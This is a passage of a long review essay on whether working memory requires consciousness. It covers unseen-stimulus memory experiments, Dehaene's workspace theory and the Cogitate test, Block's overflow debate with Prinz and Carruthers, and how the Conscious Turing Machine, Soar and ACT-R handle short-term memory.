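Contralateral delay activity is a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain that normally appears while people hold visual items in working memory. On unseen trials, it appeared only when people answered correctly.

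This result is tentative because only 14 participants had enough usable trials, and their 54% accuracy on unseen trials was not significantly above chance. The activity also appeared in trials with a mask but no grating, at a level not significantly different from that in correct unseen trials, so it may reflect attention to one side of the screen or memory of the mask. Gambarota and colleagues call their finding a proof of concept and ask for replications. Even if the finding is replicated, a silent phase could begin later, because the study used a shorter delay than Soto and Trübutschek did.

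### Faintly seen or guessed early?

Critics have two ways to explain these experiments without unconscious memory. Participants may have seen some of the squares faintly and rated them as unseen, or they may have guessed a position immediately and consciously remembered their guess.

Mistaken ratings would have to be common to explain the 2017 result. If participants remembered the mislabelled squares as well as other seen squares and guessed on the rest, about 27% of the trials they rated 1 would have to be mislabelled. If they only glimpsed the mislabelled squares and remembered them less well, the share would have to be higher.

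Mislabelled trials should also look like seen trials in the brain recordings. Lucky guesses can explain only about a third of the correct answers on unseen trials, so participants must have had some information about the position on roughly two-thirds of them. If they had consciously seen the square on all of those, the drop in alpha and beta rhythms should have been easy to find, but it was absent.

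Trübutschek and colleagues also tested whether the program that distinguished seen from unseen trials could distinguish correct unseen trials from incorrect ones. Its score peaked at 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, nearly as high as its 0.58 for seen against unseen trials. The pattern over time was erratic and quite different from the one for seen trials, which they took as evidence against mislabelling. But they acknowledged that the data were too noisy for a definite conclusion, and the MEG analyses included only 13 people.

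They also found no correlation between detection sensitivity and accuracy on unseen trials. This was weak evidence, because detecting a correlation as small as the one Vadillo and colleagues later reported would normally take about 150 participants.

Timo Stein and others argued for a stricter standard, under which experimenters would test memory only when people have no sensitivity to the stimulus. Soto and Silvanto (2016), in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?*, reply that some existing studies meet this standard. They also defend defining working memory by what it does. Excluding everyone with any sensitivity could remove the effect researchers want to study, because a person might detect a stimulus unconsciously.

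The preprint *Unmasking Unconscious Working Memory using a Bias-Free Face Ensemble Paradigm* avoids relying on ratings, which is probably better than arguing about what a rating of 1 means. Participants saw groups of emotional faces and had to choose which of two intervals contained the relevant feature, so it didn't matter how cautious they were about saying "seen". They couldn't detect the feature but could discriminate it above chance, even after a delay with distractors.

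The early-guess explanation is harder to exclude using behavioural data alone. A participant could see nothing, have a hunch that the square was at the top left and repeat "top left" silently for four seconds. The memory would then be an ordinary conscious one, and only the hunch would come from unconscious perception.

If this happened often, the MEG signal should reveal the position people were going to choose well before they chose it, as it did on seen trials. On unseen trials, Trübutschek and colleagues couldn't detect the chosen position until the response screen appeared, when it became about as easy to detect as on seen trials. This suggests that their method was sensitive enough, though choosing a position may produce a stronger signal than remembering a guess. In the 2026 lecture, Dehaene concludes that people didn't hold early guesses, or did so on only a minority of trials.

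Persuh and colleagues reviewed the evidence for an unconscious store in 2018 and concluded that it didn't support one, although they thought working memory might operate on things that people perceive unconsciously. The large replication has since made the behavioural effect much harder to dismiss. But the case for storage without either consciousness or neuronal firing still depends heavily on small brain-recording studies that failed to find a signal.

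### Rotating an unseen square

Even if the memory is unconscious, it may not be working memory. Many definitions of working memory require people to manipulate the information, and in the experiments so far they only had to remember a position or an orientation. If the information is in synapses and no neurons are firing, it's hard to see how the brain could manipulate it, and in 2017 Trübutschek and colleagues predicted that it couldn't.

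Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory*, tested this with another masked square. During the delay, a letter told participants whether to report the square's original position or the position after mentally rotating it 120 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise. They then responded and rated the square's visibility on a four-point scale. One trial in five had no square.

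Participants did better than chance on unseen trials even when they had to rotate the position. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* points out that this result alone would suggest that people can manipulate an unconscious memory. The brain recordings supported a different explanation. Before the letter appeared, beta rhythms dropped much more for seen squares than for unseen ones. After the letter, they dropped sharply in both cases.

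The recordings also showed what participants were rotating. Around the time of the letter, the signal began to indicate the starting position that would give the participant's eventual answer when rotated. It then shifted to the answer itself, in the same way for seen and unseen squares. The researchers infer that people retrieved the silent memory, became conscious of a position and rotated it consciously. CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work*, published by the institute where they did the work, also says that the effect didn't seem to come from unconscious rotation.

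The beta drop alone would be weak evidence, because any mental effort might cause it. The shift from one position to the other is more convincing, since it shows that the brain was actively representing a position and changing it. But participants still said afterwards that they hadn't seen the square, so they probably became conscious only of a hunch about where it had been. The early-guess objection is therefore partly right, because people do seem to hold a conscious guess, but they form it later, when they need it.

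Controlling attention may be another limit. Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025), in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, asked 27 people to remember the height of a target shape and ignore a distractor on the other side of the screen. A cue, wrong about 20% of the time, indicated which side the target would be on. To make the shapes invisible, the researchers showed them to one eye while flashing coloured patterns to the other.

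After three to five seconds, participants remembered unseen targets better than chance only if the cue had been correct. With visible targets, they did well even after a wrong cue, though less well than after a correct one. This suggests that people can hold an unseen shape where they already expect it, but can't use it to redirect their attention. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people seemed to store both the target and the distractor when they saw neither, but only the target when they saw both.

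Pedale and colleagues also found activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex for unseen targets, even when the cue was wrong. Prefrontal activity on its own is therefore a poor sign that something has entered the workspace. Dehaene's theory also requires a self-sustaining loop that connects distant areas.

Whether any of this counts as unconscious working memory depends on the definition. It does if working memory only has to store something temporarily to guide behaviour, which is all Nobre requires of visual working memory. If working memory requires manipulation, "unconscious short-term memory" is a better name. Baddeley's group already accepts nonconscious stores within working memory, so the experiments are a much smaller problem for its model than for a theory that equates working memory with consciousness.

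### Dehaene's position in 2026

Dehaene makes a similar distinction in his 2026 lecture on memory. Short-term memory can be dormant (his word for activity-silent), but working memory requires an active state in the workspace because people can manipulate only active contents. He predicts that people can always report what is active there. If they need something after perceiving it, they can keep it active in the workspace during the delay. If it becomes dormant, it is no longer conscious, but the brain may later restore it.

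If someone keeping a phone number in mind starts thinking about something else, then on this account the number leaves the workspace and remains as a pattern of strengthened synapses. When the person needs it again, the neurons resume firing and the number becomes conscious. If memories switch on and off as often as they did in Panichello's monkeys, the number may be unconscious much of the time even without a distraction. Dehaene raises this possibility, along with the objection that other neurons might still be active.

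An unseen stimulus can also leave a weak dormant trace without igniting the workspace, which is the main change since 2001. Dehaene and Naccache's claim that active maintenance requires consciousness still stands, but it now covers only part of what a person can remember for a few seconds.

Dehaene's terms aren't entirely consistent. He identifies working memory with active maintenance, but also says a working memory representation can go dormant. When the batteries come to mind, the phone number leaves working memory in the narrower usage, but leaves only the workspace in the broader one. Either way, he equates the workspace with the active part of working memory, which makes the two much harder to distinguish than they are in IDA.

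The lecture also covers experiments on how contents enter the active state. In work that Dehaene describes as still in preparation, Hao Zhou, Liping Wang and others had monkeys remember two locations shown in a row, each for 17 milliseconds and followed by a mask. The researchers distinguished two kinds of activity pattern in the prefrontal cortex, one that responds when a location first arrives and one that holds it in memory.

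The arrival pattern grew steadily with the contrast of the stimulus and was present even when the monkey later answered incorrectly. The memory pattern was all-or-none. On incorrect trials, none of the stimulus's activity reached it, apparently because a competing location was already active. When there was no stimulus, a location that happened to be active could still enter memory, and the monkey reported it. Dehaene takes the all-or-none step as a signature of consciousness. He is unsure whether the arrival pattern is unconscious or reflects a fleeting impression of something vague.

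Related experiments by Wang's group suggest an answer to a problem Norris raised about order. When monkeys remembered a sequence of three locations, the same population of neurons held all three, using a different combination of activity for each place in the sequence. Such a store could represent 1, 3, 1 without confusing the two ones. It could also allow the brain to rearrange the items. When the monkeys had to reproduce a sequence backwards, their brains re-encoded each location using the combination for its new place in the order.

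### The second ignition that didn't come

If the workspace can become inactive while a memory survives, it might also become inactive while a person keeps looking at something. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) tested a prediction of Dehaene's theory about this. Supporters of both theories agreed on the design and the predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium, a neutral group, ran the test by showing 256 people clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time and recording their brain activity with three methods.

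Supporters of integrated information theory expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture did. Workspace theorists expected a short ignition when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the brain has to update its model of the world both times. In between, the workspace would be free for other thoughts.

The first ignition occurred as predicted when the picture appeared, but the ignition when it disappeared was generally missing. In recordings from electrodes inside the brain, only one prefrontal site responded at both times. Prefrontal activity carried information about the picture for roughly 200 milliseconds, however long the picture stayed on the screen. The sustained synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted at the back of the brain didn't appear either.

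*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared and other areas responded when they disappeared. Dehaene's explanation in the lecture on perception is that participants had no reason to care when a picture ended, so they had probably turned to other thoughts and didn't consciously notice. He adds that an ignition at the end was never a core prediction of the theory.

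This reply is only partly after the fact, because the published plan for the test stated that an ignition should follow if the person consciously detected the picture's disappearance. But the experimenters assumed, without checking, that people were conscious of each picture for as long as it was visible.

Alex Lepauvre, Dehaene and others tried to check this in 2026 by having people make a decision about a sound while looking at the same kind of pictures. If a picture occupies the workspace, the response to the sound should be delayed. When a picture appeared, it delayed the response to the sound considerably, even if the picture itself needed no response. When it disappeared, there was almost no delay, and Dehaene suggests that expectation could explain the small effect that remained. This supports the claim that people barely noticed the pictures ending.

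The Cogitate results are therefore less damaging to Dehaene's account of maintenance than they first appear. They fit the view that ignition marks the arrival of new content and doesn't have to last as long as the content stays available. But this view commits Dehaene to the claim that people are often not conscious of a picture right in front of them, even if they believe they see it the whole time. An experimenter can't easily test this claim by asking whether the picture is still visible, because the question gives people a reason to look again, which would bring the picture back into the workspace.

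## Prinz, Carruthers and Block on whether experience depends on working memory

Dehaene's reply to the Cogitate results implies that people are conscious of less than they think. The philosopher Ned Block argues that experience has a larger capacity than working memory, so people are conscious of more than they can report. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers instead tie experience to working memory. Prinz requires only that a perception be available to working memory, while Carruthers requires that it actually be broadcast.

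### Prinz on availability

Mole (2013), in *The Conscious Brain*, a review of Prinz's book of the same name, describes a theory that Prinz calls AIR, for "attended intermediate representation". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain represents a scene at several levels, from isolated edges to abstract categories. Only an intermediate level, which represents surfaces and shapes from the person's point of view, matches what people experience.
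2. The brain can represent something without the person being conscious of it, so a further process must make the difference.
3. That process is attention. Perceptions become conscious when people attend to them, and not otherwise.
4. Attention is whatever allows information to enter working memory.
5. A perception is therefore conscious when, and only when, attention makes an intermediate representation available to working memory.

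People with unilateral neglect, who fail to attend to one side of what is in front of them, illustrate the second step. One such patient saw no difference between two pictures of a house, one with flames coming out of the left window, but consistently preferred the one without flames.

Being available to working memory is a weaker requirement than being stored in it. A person can be conscious of a star in the night sky without encoding it in working memory, as long as attention has made it available for encoding.

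Mole worries that the fourth step makes the theory circular. Psychologists often explain working memory by executive control, and if that means control by a conscious person, Prinz is explaining consciousness in terms of itself. Prinz avoids this by defining working memory as a particular brain system rather than as anything that does a certain job. As a result, a memory store could do everything human working memory does and still not count as working memory. Prinz leaves open whether working memory in cephalopods, such as octopuses, produces consciousness.

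### Carruthers on sensory broadcasts

Carruthers treats working memory and the global workspace as the same thing. Beninger (2019), in *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory*, criticises his argument about what can enter it:

1. Attention acts only on mid-level sensory areas of the brain.
2. A content enters working memory only if attention boosts it enough for a global broadcast.
3. Everything in working memory therefore has a sensory form.

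On this view, hearing a phone number and keeping it in mind involve much the same process. While someone reads the number aloud, the listener's brain broadcasts the sound of the speaker's voice. Afterwards, the listener keeps the digits broadcast by directing attention at an inner voice. Abstract meanings can be broadcast too, but only when attached to something sensory, as the meaning of "dinner is ready" is attached to the sound of the words. Carruthers thinks that the meaning may influence the experience, but that only the fine-grained sensory content is part of it.

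Beninger points to some evidence that attention also acts outside the sensory areas, and that working memory can hold contents with no sensory form. Part of his case rests on aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, but this isn't decisive because someone without visual images might still use inner speech. Even if Beninger is right, Carruthers could keep his account of experience, which already excludes purely conceptual contents.

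Carruthers and Beninger also disagree about whether a phone number stays in working memory when someone briefly stops thinking about it. In Carruthers's view, the number leaves working memory because it is no longer broadcast, so it must survive in some other form. Beninger would say it stays, because he thinks working memory can include unconscious contents that a person can bring back at will.

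### Block's overflow argument

Block separates phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, from access to its contents for reasoning and report. He sets out his argument in Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, and defends it in Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*. Its main steps are:

1. People who briefly see a display of many items say that they saw all or almost all of them.
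2. Experiments with cues show that detailed information about most of the items survives after the display vanishes.
3. The best explanation is that people experience those details.
4. Working memory, which Block equates with the global workspace, holds about four items.
5. Experience therefore has a larger capacity than working memory, and the two depend on at least partly different systems.

On Block's view, a person could have accessed any one of the items, even though most go unaccessed. Similarly, any particular lottery ticket could win, even though most tickets have to lose.

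Prinz could accept much of this. If attention makes all 12 letters available to working memory and only four get in, experience overflows what working memory holds, but everything experienced is still available to it. Block objects to defining access so broadly, because people can also shift their attention to things they are not yet conscious of. But Prinz's condition is stricter, since attention must already have made the content available. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether attention can cover 12 letters at once.

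### Cues that come after the display

George Sperling ran the original experiment in 1960. He showed people three rows of four letters, typically for a twentieth of a second, and they could name only about four letters. He then tried playing a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate a row. People could name about 3.5 letters from whichever row he chose. They didn't know the row in advance, so they must still have had about 3.5 letters from each row, or 10.5 of the 12, when the tone sounded. The advantage usually disappears if the tone is delayed by half a second.

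Landman and colleagues (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, found a longer-lasting effect. They showed eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then another display in which one rectangle might have changed orientation. They estimated how many rectangles people remembered with Cowan's K, which corrects for guessing:

K = N × (H − F)

Here N is the number of items, H is the proportion of changes that people detect, and F is the proportion of unchanged trials on which they wrongly report a change. With eight rectangles, an H of 0.75 and an F of 0.25 give a K of 4.

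That was roughly the result when the cue came with the new display. A cue during the blank raised K to between 6 and 7, even 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had vanished. Landman and colleagues sometimes cued the wrong rectangle before the right one. This did not reduce performance, so attending to one item evidently left the others available.

Sligte, Scholte and Lamme used up to 32 rectangles in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?* (2008). The table includes Block's figures for their results.

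| Display | Estimate without an early enough cue | Cue right after the display | Later cue, before anything new appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperling, 12 letters | About 4 | About 10.5 | Little advantage after half a second |
| Landman and colleagues, 8 rectangles | 4 | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7, up to 1.5 seconds |
| Sligte and colleagues, 8 rectangles | 4 | Nearly all, with a strong after-image | 7 after 1 second, 6 after 2.5, 5 after 4 |
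| Sligte and colleagues, 32 rectangles | Just over 4 | Nearly 32 with a strong after-image, 17 to 20 with a weak one | About 16 after 1 second |

The after-image explains much of the benefit of an immediate cue, but not of a late one. A flash of light removed the difference between strong and weak after-images when it came before an immediate cue, but had no effect before a late cue. A pattern of new rectangles in the same places eliminated the late cue's benefit. Sligte and colleagues concluded that there is a "fragile" visual short-term memory between the after-image and working memory. It lasts at least four seconds unless something similar overwrites it, and it holds at least twice as much as working memory.

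They also considered whether people were remembering groups of rectangles as single shapes. Changing the surrounding rectangles between displays exaggerated the cue's benefit by about 20%, but most of it remained. With letters and other complex figures, which are harder to group, both capacities shrank, but the fragile store still held about twice as much.

Block cites further evidence that fragile memory is separate from working memory. Drawing attention away from the task hurt working memory much more than fragile memory, and a magnetic pulse to a prefrontal area involved in working memory impaired only working memory.

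Zerr, Gayet and colleagues (2021), in *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, think that late cues instead help people redistribute attention within working memory. If a cue gave access to a separate store large enough for the whole display, people should become nearly perfect with practice. Ten students each spent 12 hours on displays of 12 bars, completing more than 40,000 trials in total. The cue's benefit appeared after a few hundred trials and then stayed at about two items.

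This is strong evidence that practice alone doesn't produce Sligte's very high estimates. But Zerr and colleagues showed a noise mask before the cue, which might have erased some of the fragile memory they were looking for. Noise may be less disruptive than new rectangles, so it's unclear how much the mask mattered. If Zerr and colleagues' interpretation is right, late cues provide little support for Block's view, and he has to rely mainly on Sperling's much briefer store.

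Prinz assigns Soto's unseen grating to the fragile store so that it doesn't count as an unconscious content available to working memory, whereas Block thinks the same kind of store can hold conscious details. The mask that Soto and colleagues used to hide the grating is a problem for Prinz's explanation, because a mask with a similar pattern should have erased a fragile memory.

### Do people experience only the gist?

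Critics of Block, including Carruthers, accept that the brain keeps the details but deny that people are conscious of them all. In their view, someone in Sperling's experiment is conscious of seeing an array of letters and perhaps of what a few of them are. The other letters' identities remain unconscious until the tone directs attention to them. People may think they saw every letter because each one becomes clear when they attend to it, as a child might think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

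Block himself describes a case where people overestimate the detail in front of them. Experimenters tracked readers' eyes and kept the text normal only from a few letters to the left of their gaze to about 15 letters to the right. The rest was garbled, but readers thought the whole page was normal. According to Block, people build up a page over many glances and mistake this for a single view. Sperling's display was too brief for multiple glances, so the illusion doesn't directly apply to his experiment, but it does show that impressions of detail can be wrong.

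One of Block's answers to the gist theory is that he finds it hard to imagine experiencing a rectangle that is clearly not square but neither horizontal nor vertical. Landman's participants looked at the rectangles for half a second, and the shapes didn't seem vague to them. Critics compare gist to peripheral vision, where people may see movement without a definite shape. Block replies that specialised motion circuits probably explain this. His point is reasonable for large, clear rectangles, but it relies on people's ability to judge their own experience, which the critics question.

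He also argues that unconscious memory is too weak to do what the gist theory requires. Soto's participants were right only slightly more than half the time about a single unseen grating, while Sligte's could remember five of eight rectangles after four seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Soto's grating was faint and masked. Unconscious information about a clearly visible rectangle could be much stronger.

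An experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and his co-workers gives the reports some support. They split a five-by-five grid of dots, with one dot missing, into two groups of 12 and showed one group after the other. In separate trials, people rated whether they seemed to see one complete grid or two partial ones. These ratings correlated closely with how well people could find the missing dot, which suggests that they can judge some aspects of a fading image accurately.

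*Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* offers more ambiguous evidence. People had less insight into the accuracy of their iconic memory, the brief store Sperling studied, than of their working memory, but their insight was still better than chance. Some of the extra detail in iconic memory may therefore be conscious, or people may have learned to judge how reliable their guesses are.

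According to *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, Morten Overgaard thinks that overflow is possible but that existing data don't demonstrate it. This seems right, because the experiments provide good evidence that the brain keeps more detail than people can report, but the claim that people experience that detail still depends mostly on what they say they saw.

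### The global playground

In 2024 Block revised his account of access. His *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* draws on an experiment in which Claire Sergent and her co-workers recorded brain activity while people listened to vowels in noise. When people had to report the vowels, vowels at the threshold of hearing produced either widespread activity or very little. The widespread activity predicted whether people would report hearing them.

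In other sessions, participants had unrelated tasks, such as looking for a green circle. The vowels could still produce widespread activity, but not in the prefrontal areas involved in making decisions and controlling behaviour. Sergent's group called this smaller network the "global playground". Content in this network is widely available even if the person has no task that uses it. Block considers the playground a better basis for access than the workspace, whose activity also reflects deciding what to report.

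He doesn't identify the playground with experience. When the experimenters asked what was on people's minds, only 19% of answers were "the sound", and that answer was more common after playground activity. People mostly gave other answers when identifying vowels wasn't their task, even at noise levels where they identified about 95% of the vowels when it was.

Block suggests that the participants may still have heard the vowels in the background, as a lecturer can hear a garbage truck while thinking about a student's question. Playground activity would then reflect thinking about a sound rather than hearing it. But people who can hear a vowel when they listen for it might not experience it when busy with something else, so the experiment doesn't establish that the participants experienced the vowels without playground activity.

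### Conceptual short-term memory

Both sides of the overflow debate mainly discuss sensory memory and working memory. In *Conceptual short term memory in perception and thought*, the psychologist Mary Potter (2012) proposes another possibility, a store that quickly combines what people perceive with related concepts from long-term memory so that they can find meaningful patterns. Its capacity is large but poorly defined. Unlike sensory memory, it includes meanings, and unlike working memory, it holds most of its contents very briefly.

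In *Consciousness, Perception, and Short-Term Memory*, Shevlin (2016) suggests that perceptual experience is the process of categorising what we perceive through a store of this kind. On Block's reading of Sperling's results, people experience the shapes of most letters but can apply specific concepts, such as "R", to only about four. With a conceptual store, they might instead briefly recognise many more letters but lose most of them before they could report them, because working memory would limit how many they keep.

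Potter describes this store as largely unconscious, which is a problem for Shevlin's proposal. Shevlin could reply that people fail to report its contents because they forget them almost immediately. He would then face Block's problem of showing that people experienced something they didn't report. Researchers also haven't settled whether a separate store exists. Shevlin's *Current controversies in the cognitive science of short-term memory* lists the number of short-term memory systems among the field's open questions.

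### What a store would have to do

Suppose one of Sperling's letters is an R, and the tone hasn't sounded yet. The positions differ on what working memory must do for the person to experience that letter's shape.

| Position | Must working memory hold the R? | Must working memory be able to receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prinz | No | Yes, and attention must already have made it available |
| Carruthers | Yes, because working memory consists of what the brain is broadcasting | Yes |
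| Block | No | No, since experience depends on sensory systems |
| Shevlin | No | No, but a conceptual store must help to categorise it |

As in Dehaene's theory, a system can hold a content without having a copy of it. For Carruthers, the representation can stay in a sensory area while attention keeps it in the broadcast. In a 2024 paper, Block suggests that workspace theories could rely on pointers in the prefrontal cortex, which other processes would follow to the perceptual details when they need them.

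Block holds that experience requires neither storage in working memory nor the possibility of it. The cueing experiments can't show the second part, because people in them could access any item if the cue came early enough. A better test would be an experience that could never enter working memory. Block discusses a patient known as G.K., whose brain shows activity in an area for recognising faces even when he says he doesn't see a face. If G.K. experiences the face anyway, his reports can't reveal it, so Block has to rely on which theory best explains all the evidence about the brain and behaviour.

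## The Conscious Turing Machine, Soar and ACT-R as designs whose short-term store every module can read

Philosophers can disagree about G.K. partly because nobody knows exactly how his brain shares information. Programmers know how their own systems share it, so disputes over whether a program has a global workspace are mostly about what should count as one. The Conscious Turing Machine, Soar and ACT-R each have a component called short-term or working memory that much of the system can read, but these components work very differently.

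### A short-term memory that holds one chunk

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum based the Conscious Turing Machine (CTM) on Baars's theatre metaphor. It is a mathematical model of consciousness, and they don't intend it as a model of the brain. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, define it by seven parts:

- Short-term memory (STM) is the stage, and holds one chunk of information at a time.
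- Long-term memory (LTM) is the audience, which consists of 2²⁴ processors, or about 17 million.
- The Up-Tree is a branching structure in which the processors' chunks compete to enter STM.
- The Down-Tree carries the winning chunk from STM to every processor.
- Links let processors communicate directly, without going through STM.
- Input carries information from the sensors to the processors.
- Output carries instructions from the processors to the motors.

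The CTM's terms can confuse readers who know them from psychology. The Blums concede that STM is "not much of a memory at all" and describe it as a buffer and broadcasting station. It does no processing, so the CTM cannot manipulate a phone number there, for example. They would put Baddeley's phonological loop, visuospatial sketchpad and episodic buffer among the processors that make up the CTM's long-term memory, so most of what psychologists call working memory would belong there.

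A chunk consists of an address, a time, a gist, a value and some auxiliary information. The address identifies the processor that made the chunk. The gist is the content, which can be a fact, a question or a request. The value is a positive or negative number that the processor assigns to the gist to show how important or urgent it is and whether it is good or bad.

A gist has up to eight "words", each pointing to a chunk that STM broadcast earlier. A seven-digit phone number could therefore fit in one chunk if the CTM already had a word for each digit. This makes it hard to compare the CTM's capacity of one chunk with the four chunks Cowan attributes to people.

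Older descriptions use different terms. *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025) lists the parts of a chunk as address, time, gist, weight, intensity and mood. Blum and Blum now call the weight "value" and put the intensity and mood in the auxiliary information. "Conscious awareness" used to mean that all the processors receive a chunk. Blum and Blum now call that "conscious attention", and use "conscious awareness" only when all the processors also look up what the words in the gist mean.

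### How a chunk wins

At every tick of the CTM's clock, each processor enters a chunk at the bottom of the Up-Tree. Neighbouring chunks compete in pairs, and the winner of each pair moves up to compete with the winner of the next. A weighted random draw decides each match. In the simplest version, a chunk's chance of winning is its intensity divided by the sum of the two intensities. A chunk's intensity starts as its value without the sign, and the winner adds the loser's intensity to its own.

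Suppose there are only four processors, whose chunks have values of 3, 1, 4 and 2:

1. The 3 meets the 1 and wins with probability 3/4. Whichever wins moves up with an intensity of 4.
2. The 4 meets the 2. Whichever wins moves up with an intensity of 6.
3. In the final, the chunk with an intensity of 4 wins with probability 4/10.

The chunk that started with 3 enters STM with probability 3/4 × 4/10 = 3/10, which is its share of the total. The other chunks win with probabilities of 1/10, 4/10 and 2/10.

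The result is simple because the 4 in the denominator of the first fraction cancels the 4 in the numerator of the second, and the same cancellation happens at every level of a larger tree. Blum and Blum prove that a chunk's chance of winning therefore doesn't depend on where its processor sits, which matters because the processors can't move. If winners kept only their original intensity, the 3 would win about 36% of the time in this arrangement but 28% if it met the 4 in the first round.

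The Blums chose a random competition because a simple deterministic one could leave a chunk out indefinitely. If the highest value always won, a chunk with a value of 1,024 would never enter STM while another stayed at 1,025. With the coin tosses, each gets about half the broadcasts. Suppose the clock ticks ten times a second and the chunk with a phone number keeps a 3/10 share for 15 seconds, or 150 ticks. STM would broadcast the number about 45 times and other chunks the rest of the time.

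A setting called the disposition, *d*, can bias the competition towards good or bad news. It replaces the intensity in each coin toss with

intensity + *d* × mood

where the mood starts out as the value with its sign, and the winner of a match also adds the loser's mood to its own. Suppose the chunk with an intensity of 3 is bad news, with a value of −3, and the other three are good. With a *d* of 0.5, the four chunks count as 1.5, 1.5, 6 and 3, and the bad news wins only one time in eight. With a *d* of 1 it can't win at all, which the Blums compare to mania.

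### What the audience does with a broadcast

STM holds each winner for only one tick, but every processor permanently stores every chunk it receives. The CTM therefore keeps a phone number after a single broadcast, without rehearsal. Processors must also spend some of their free time on the chunk, and more if its value is far from zero.

Blum and Blum give the example of someone who can't remember a woman's name at a party. The processor that needs the name gets its question into STM, which broadcasts it to the other processors. One responds that they met in a neuroscience class, and another wrongly suggests that her name probably starts with S. Each response has to win a competition for STM before the other processors can build on it. An hour later, after a processor has suggested the letter T, another produces "Tina". A learning algorithm then lowers the values that the mistaken processor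 assigns to its chunks and raises the values assigned by the processor that suggested T.

In this example, the CTM broadcasts a query to every processor, so the processor that needs the name doesn't have to specify where it is stored. The answer is also broadcast to every processor, so the query and the answer each take up the only slot in STM. Links between processors reduce this traffic. When STM broadcasts chunks from two processors one tick after the other, the CTM links those processors, and they can then communicate without STM. The Blums use this to explain why riding a bicycle takes conscious attention at first but becomes mostly automatic.

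In *CTM-AI*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the first working version with both Blums as co-authors. Its processors include language models and software tools. Fewer than ten are usually active at once, so it replaces the tree with a single random draw based on softmax. With scores of 3, 1, 4 and 2 and a softmax temperature of 1, the third chunk would have a 64% chance of winning, compared with 40% under the Blums' tree, and the first chunk would have 24% instead of 30%.

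The system also changes the broadcast. If the winning chunk's score is above a threshold, the system outputs it as the answer and stops. Otherwise it broadcasts the chunk and starts another round. Yu and colleagues call the final answer conscious, but the processors never receive it, so it doesn't fit the Blums' definition of conscious attention. Linked processors also send each other questions directly, so the system combines broadcast with retrieval by query. It detected sarcasm and humour with about 72% accuracy, better than the other systems in the comparison, but this result can't be credited to the broadcast alone.

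### Soar's large working memory

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of memories and processes that programmers supply with knowledge for particular tasks. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes its working memory as holding the agent's perceptions, goals, intermediate results and imagined situations. Each entry is a three-part fact, such as "block B1", "is on" and "table T1", and the number of entries is unlimited.

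Soar's skills consist of if-then rules, which respond to whatever is in working memory. They work together in a repeating decision cycle:

1. New information from the senses and long-term memory enters working memory.
2. All the rules that match the contents fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, some propose operators (possible next steps in reasoning or action), and others rate the proposals.
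3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the ratings to select one operator.
4. The rules for that operator carry it out by changing working memory.
5. Soar sends any resulting commands to the other modules, such as the one that controls movement.

Soar reaches an impasse when it lacks the knowledge to choose or carry out an operator. It then creates a substate, an extra region of working memory where the agent can work on the problem with the same cycle.

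How long an entry lasts in Soar's working memory depends on how it got there. The University of Michigan's *The Soar Architecture* explains that a conclusion disappears when the facts that support it change, and sensory data disappears when it is no longer valid. What an operator writes normally stays until something removes it. Soar can also drop entries that the agent hasn't used enough, but *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) notes that people rarely use this option.

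### ACT-R's buffers

The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R is also a rule-based cognitive architecture, but its main purpose is to model human behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes specialised modules that place chunks, small records with several labelled slots, in buffers where the rule system can detect them. Each buffer holds one chunk. The buffers include one for the current goal, one for what the agent sees and one for facts retrieved from long-term memory.

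ACT-R fires only one rule at a time. When several rules match the buffers, it chooses partly by their utility, a number it learns from past rewards. A chunk stays in its buffer until something overwrites or clears it. ACT-R saves a cleared chunk in declarative memory, its long-term memory for facts, and a rule can request it later.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of what newer agents could take from these architectures, argues that ACT-R solves the problem of bounded memory access rather than storage in general. Laird points out that, because of this limit, ACT-R agents have to keep moving intermediate results in and out of declarative memory, and programmers often add buffers for particular tasks. An agent for processing language may have several extra buffers. The number of buffers is therefore fixed for any one agent but varies between agents.

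### Adding four and three

A simple sum shows how both architectures use their working memory. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* represents the fact that 4 + 3 = 7 as a chunk with two slots for the numbers to add and one for the sum. In a simplified ACT-R model, the addition could go like this:

1. The goal buffer holds a chunk with "four", "three" and an empty slot for the answer.
2. A rule matches this chunk and asks declarative memory for an addition fact with those two numbers.
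3. Declarative memory returns the fact to the retrieval buffer. This is faster if the agent has used the fact often or recently.
4. Another rule matches both buffers and copies "seven" into the goal chunk.
5. A further rule sends a command to the motor module to type the answer.

Soar has an existing agent for this kind of problem, which the University of Michigan's *Arithmetic* describes. It adds numbers column by column without any built-in mathematical functions. Instead, it has a table of every single-digit addition. Soar's rules can test only working memory, so the table has to be there unless a programmer moves it to long-term memory. In outline, the agent works as follows:

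1. Working memory contains the column with the 4 and the 3, along with the table.
2. A rule proposes an operator called process-column, and Soar selects it.
3. As part of this operator, another one called compute-result finds the entry for 4 and 3 and writes down a 7, with nothing to carry.
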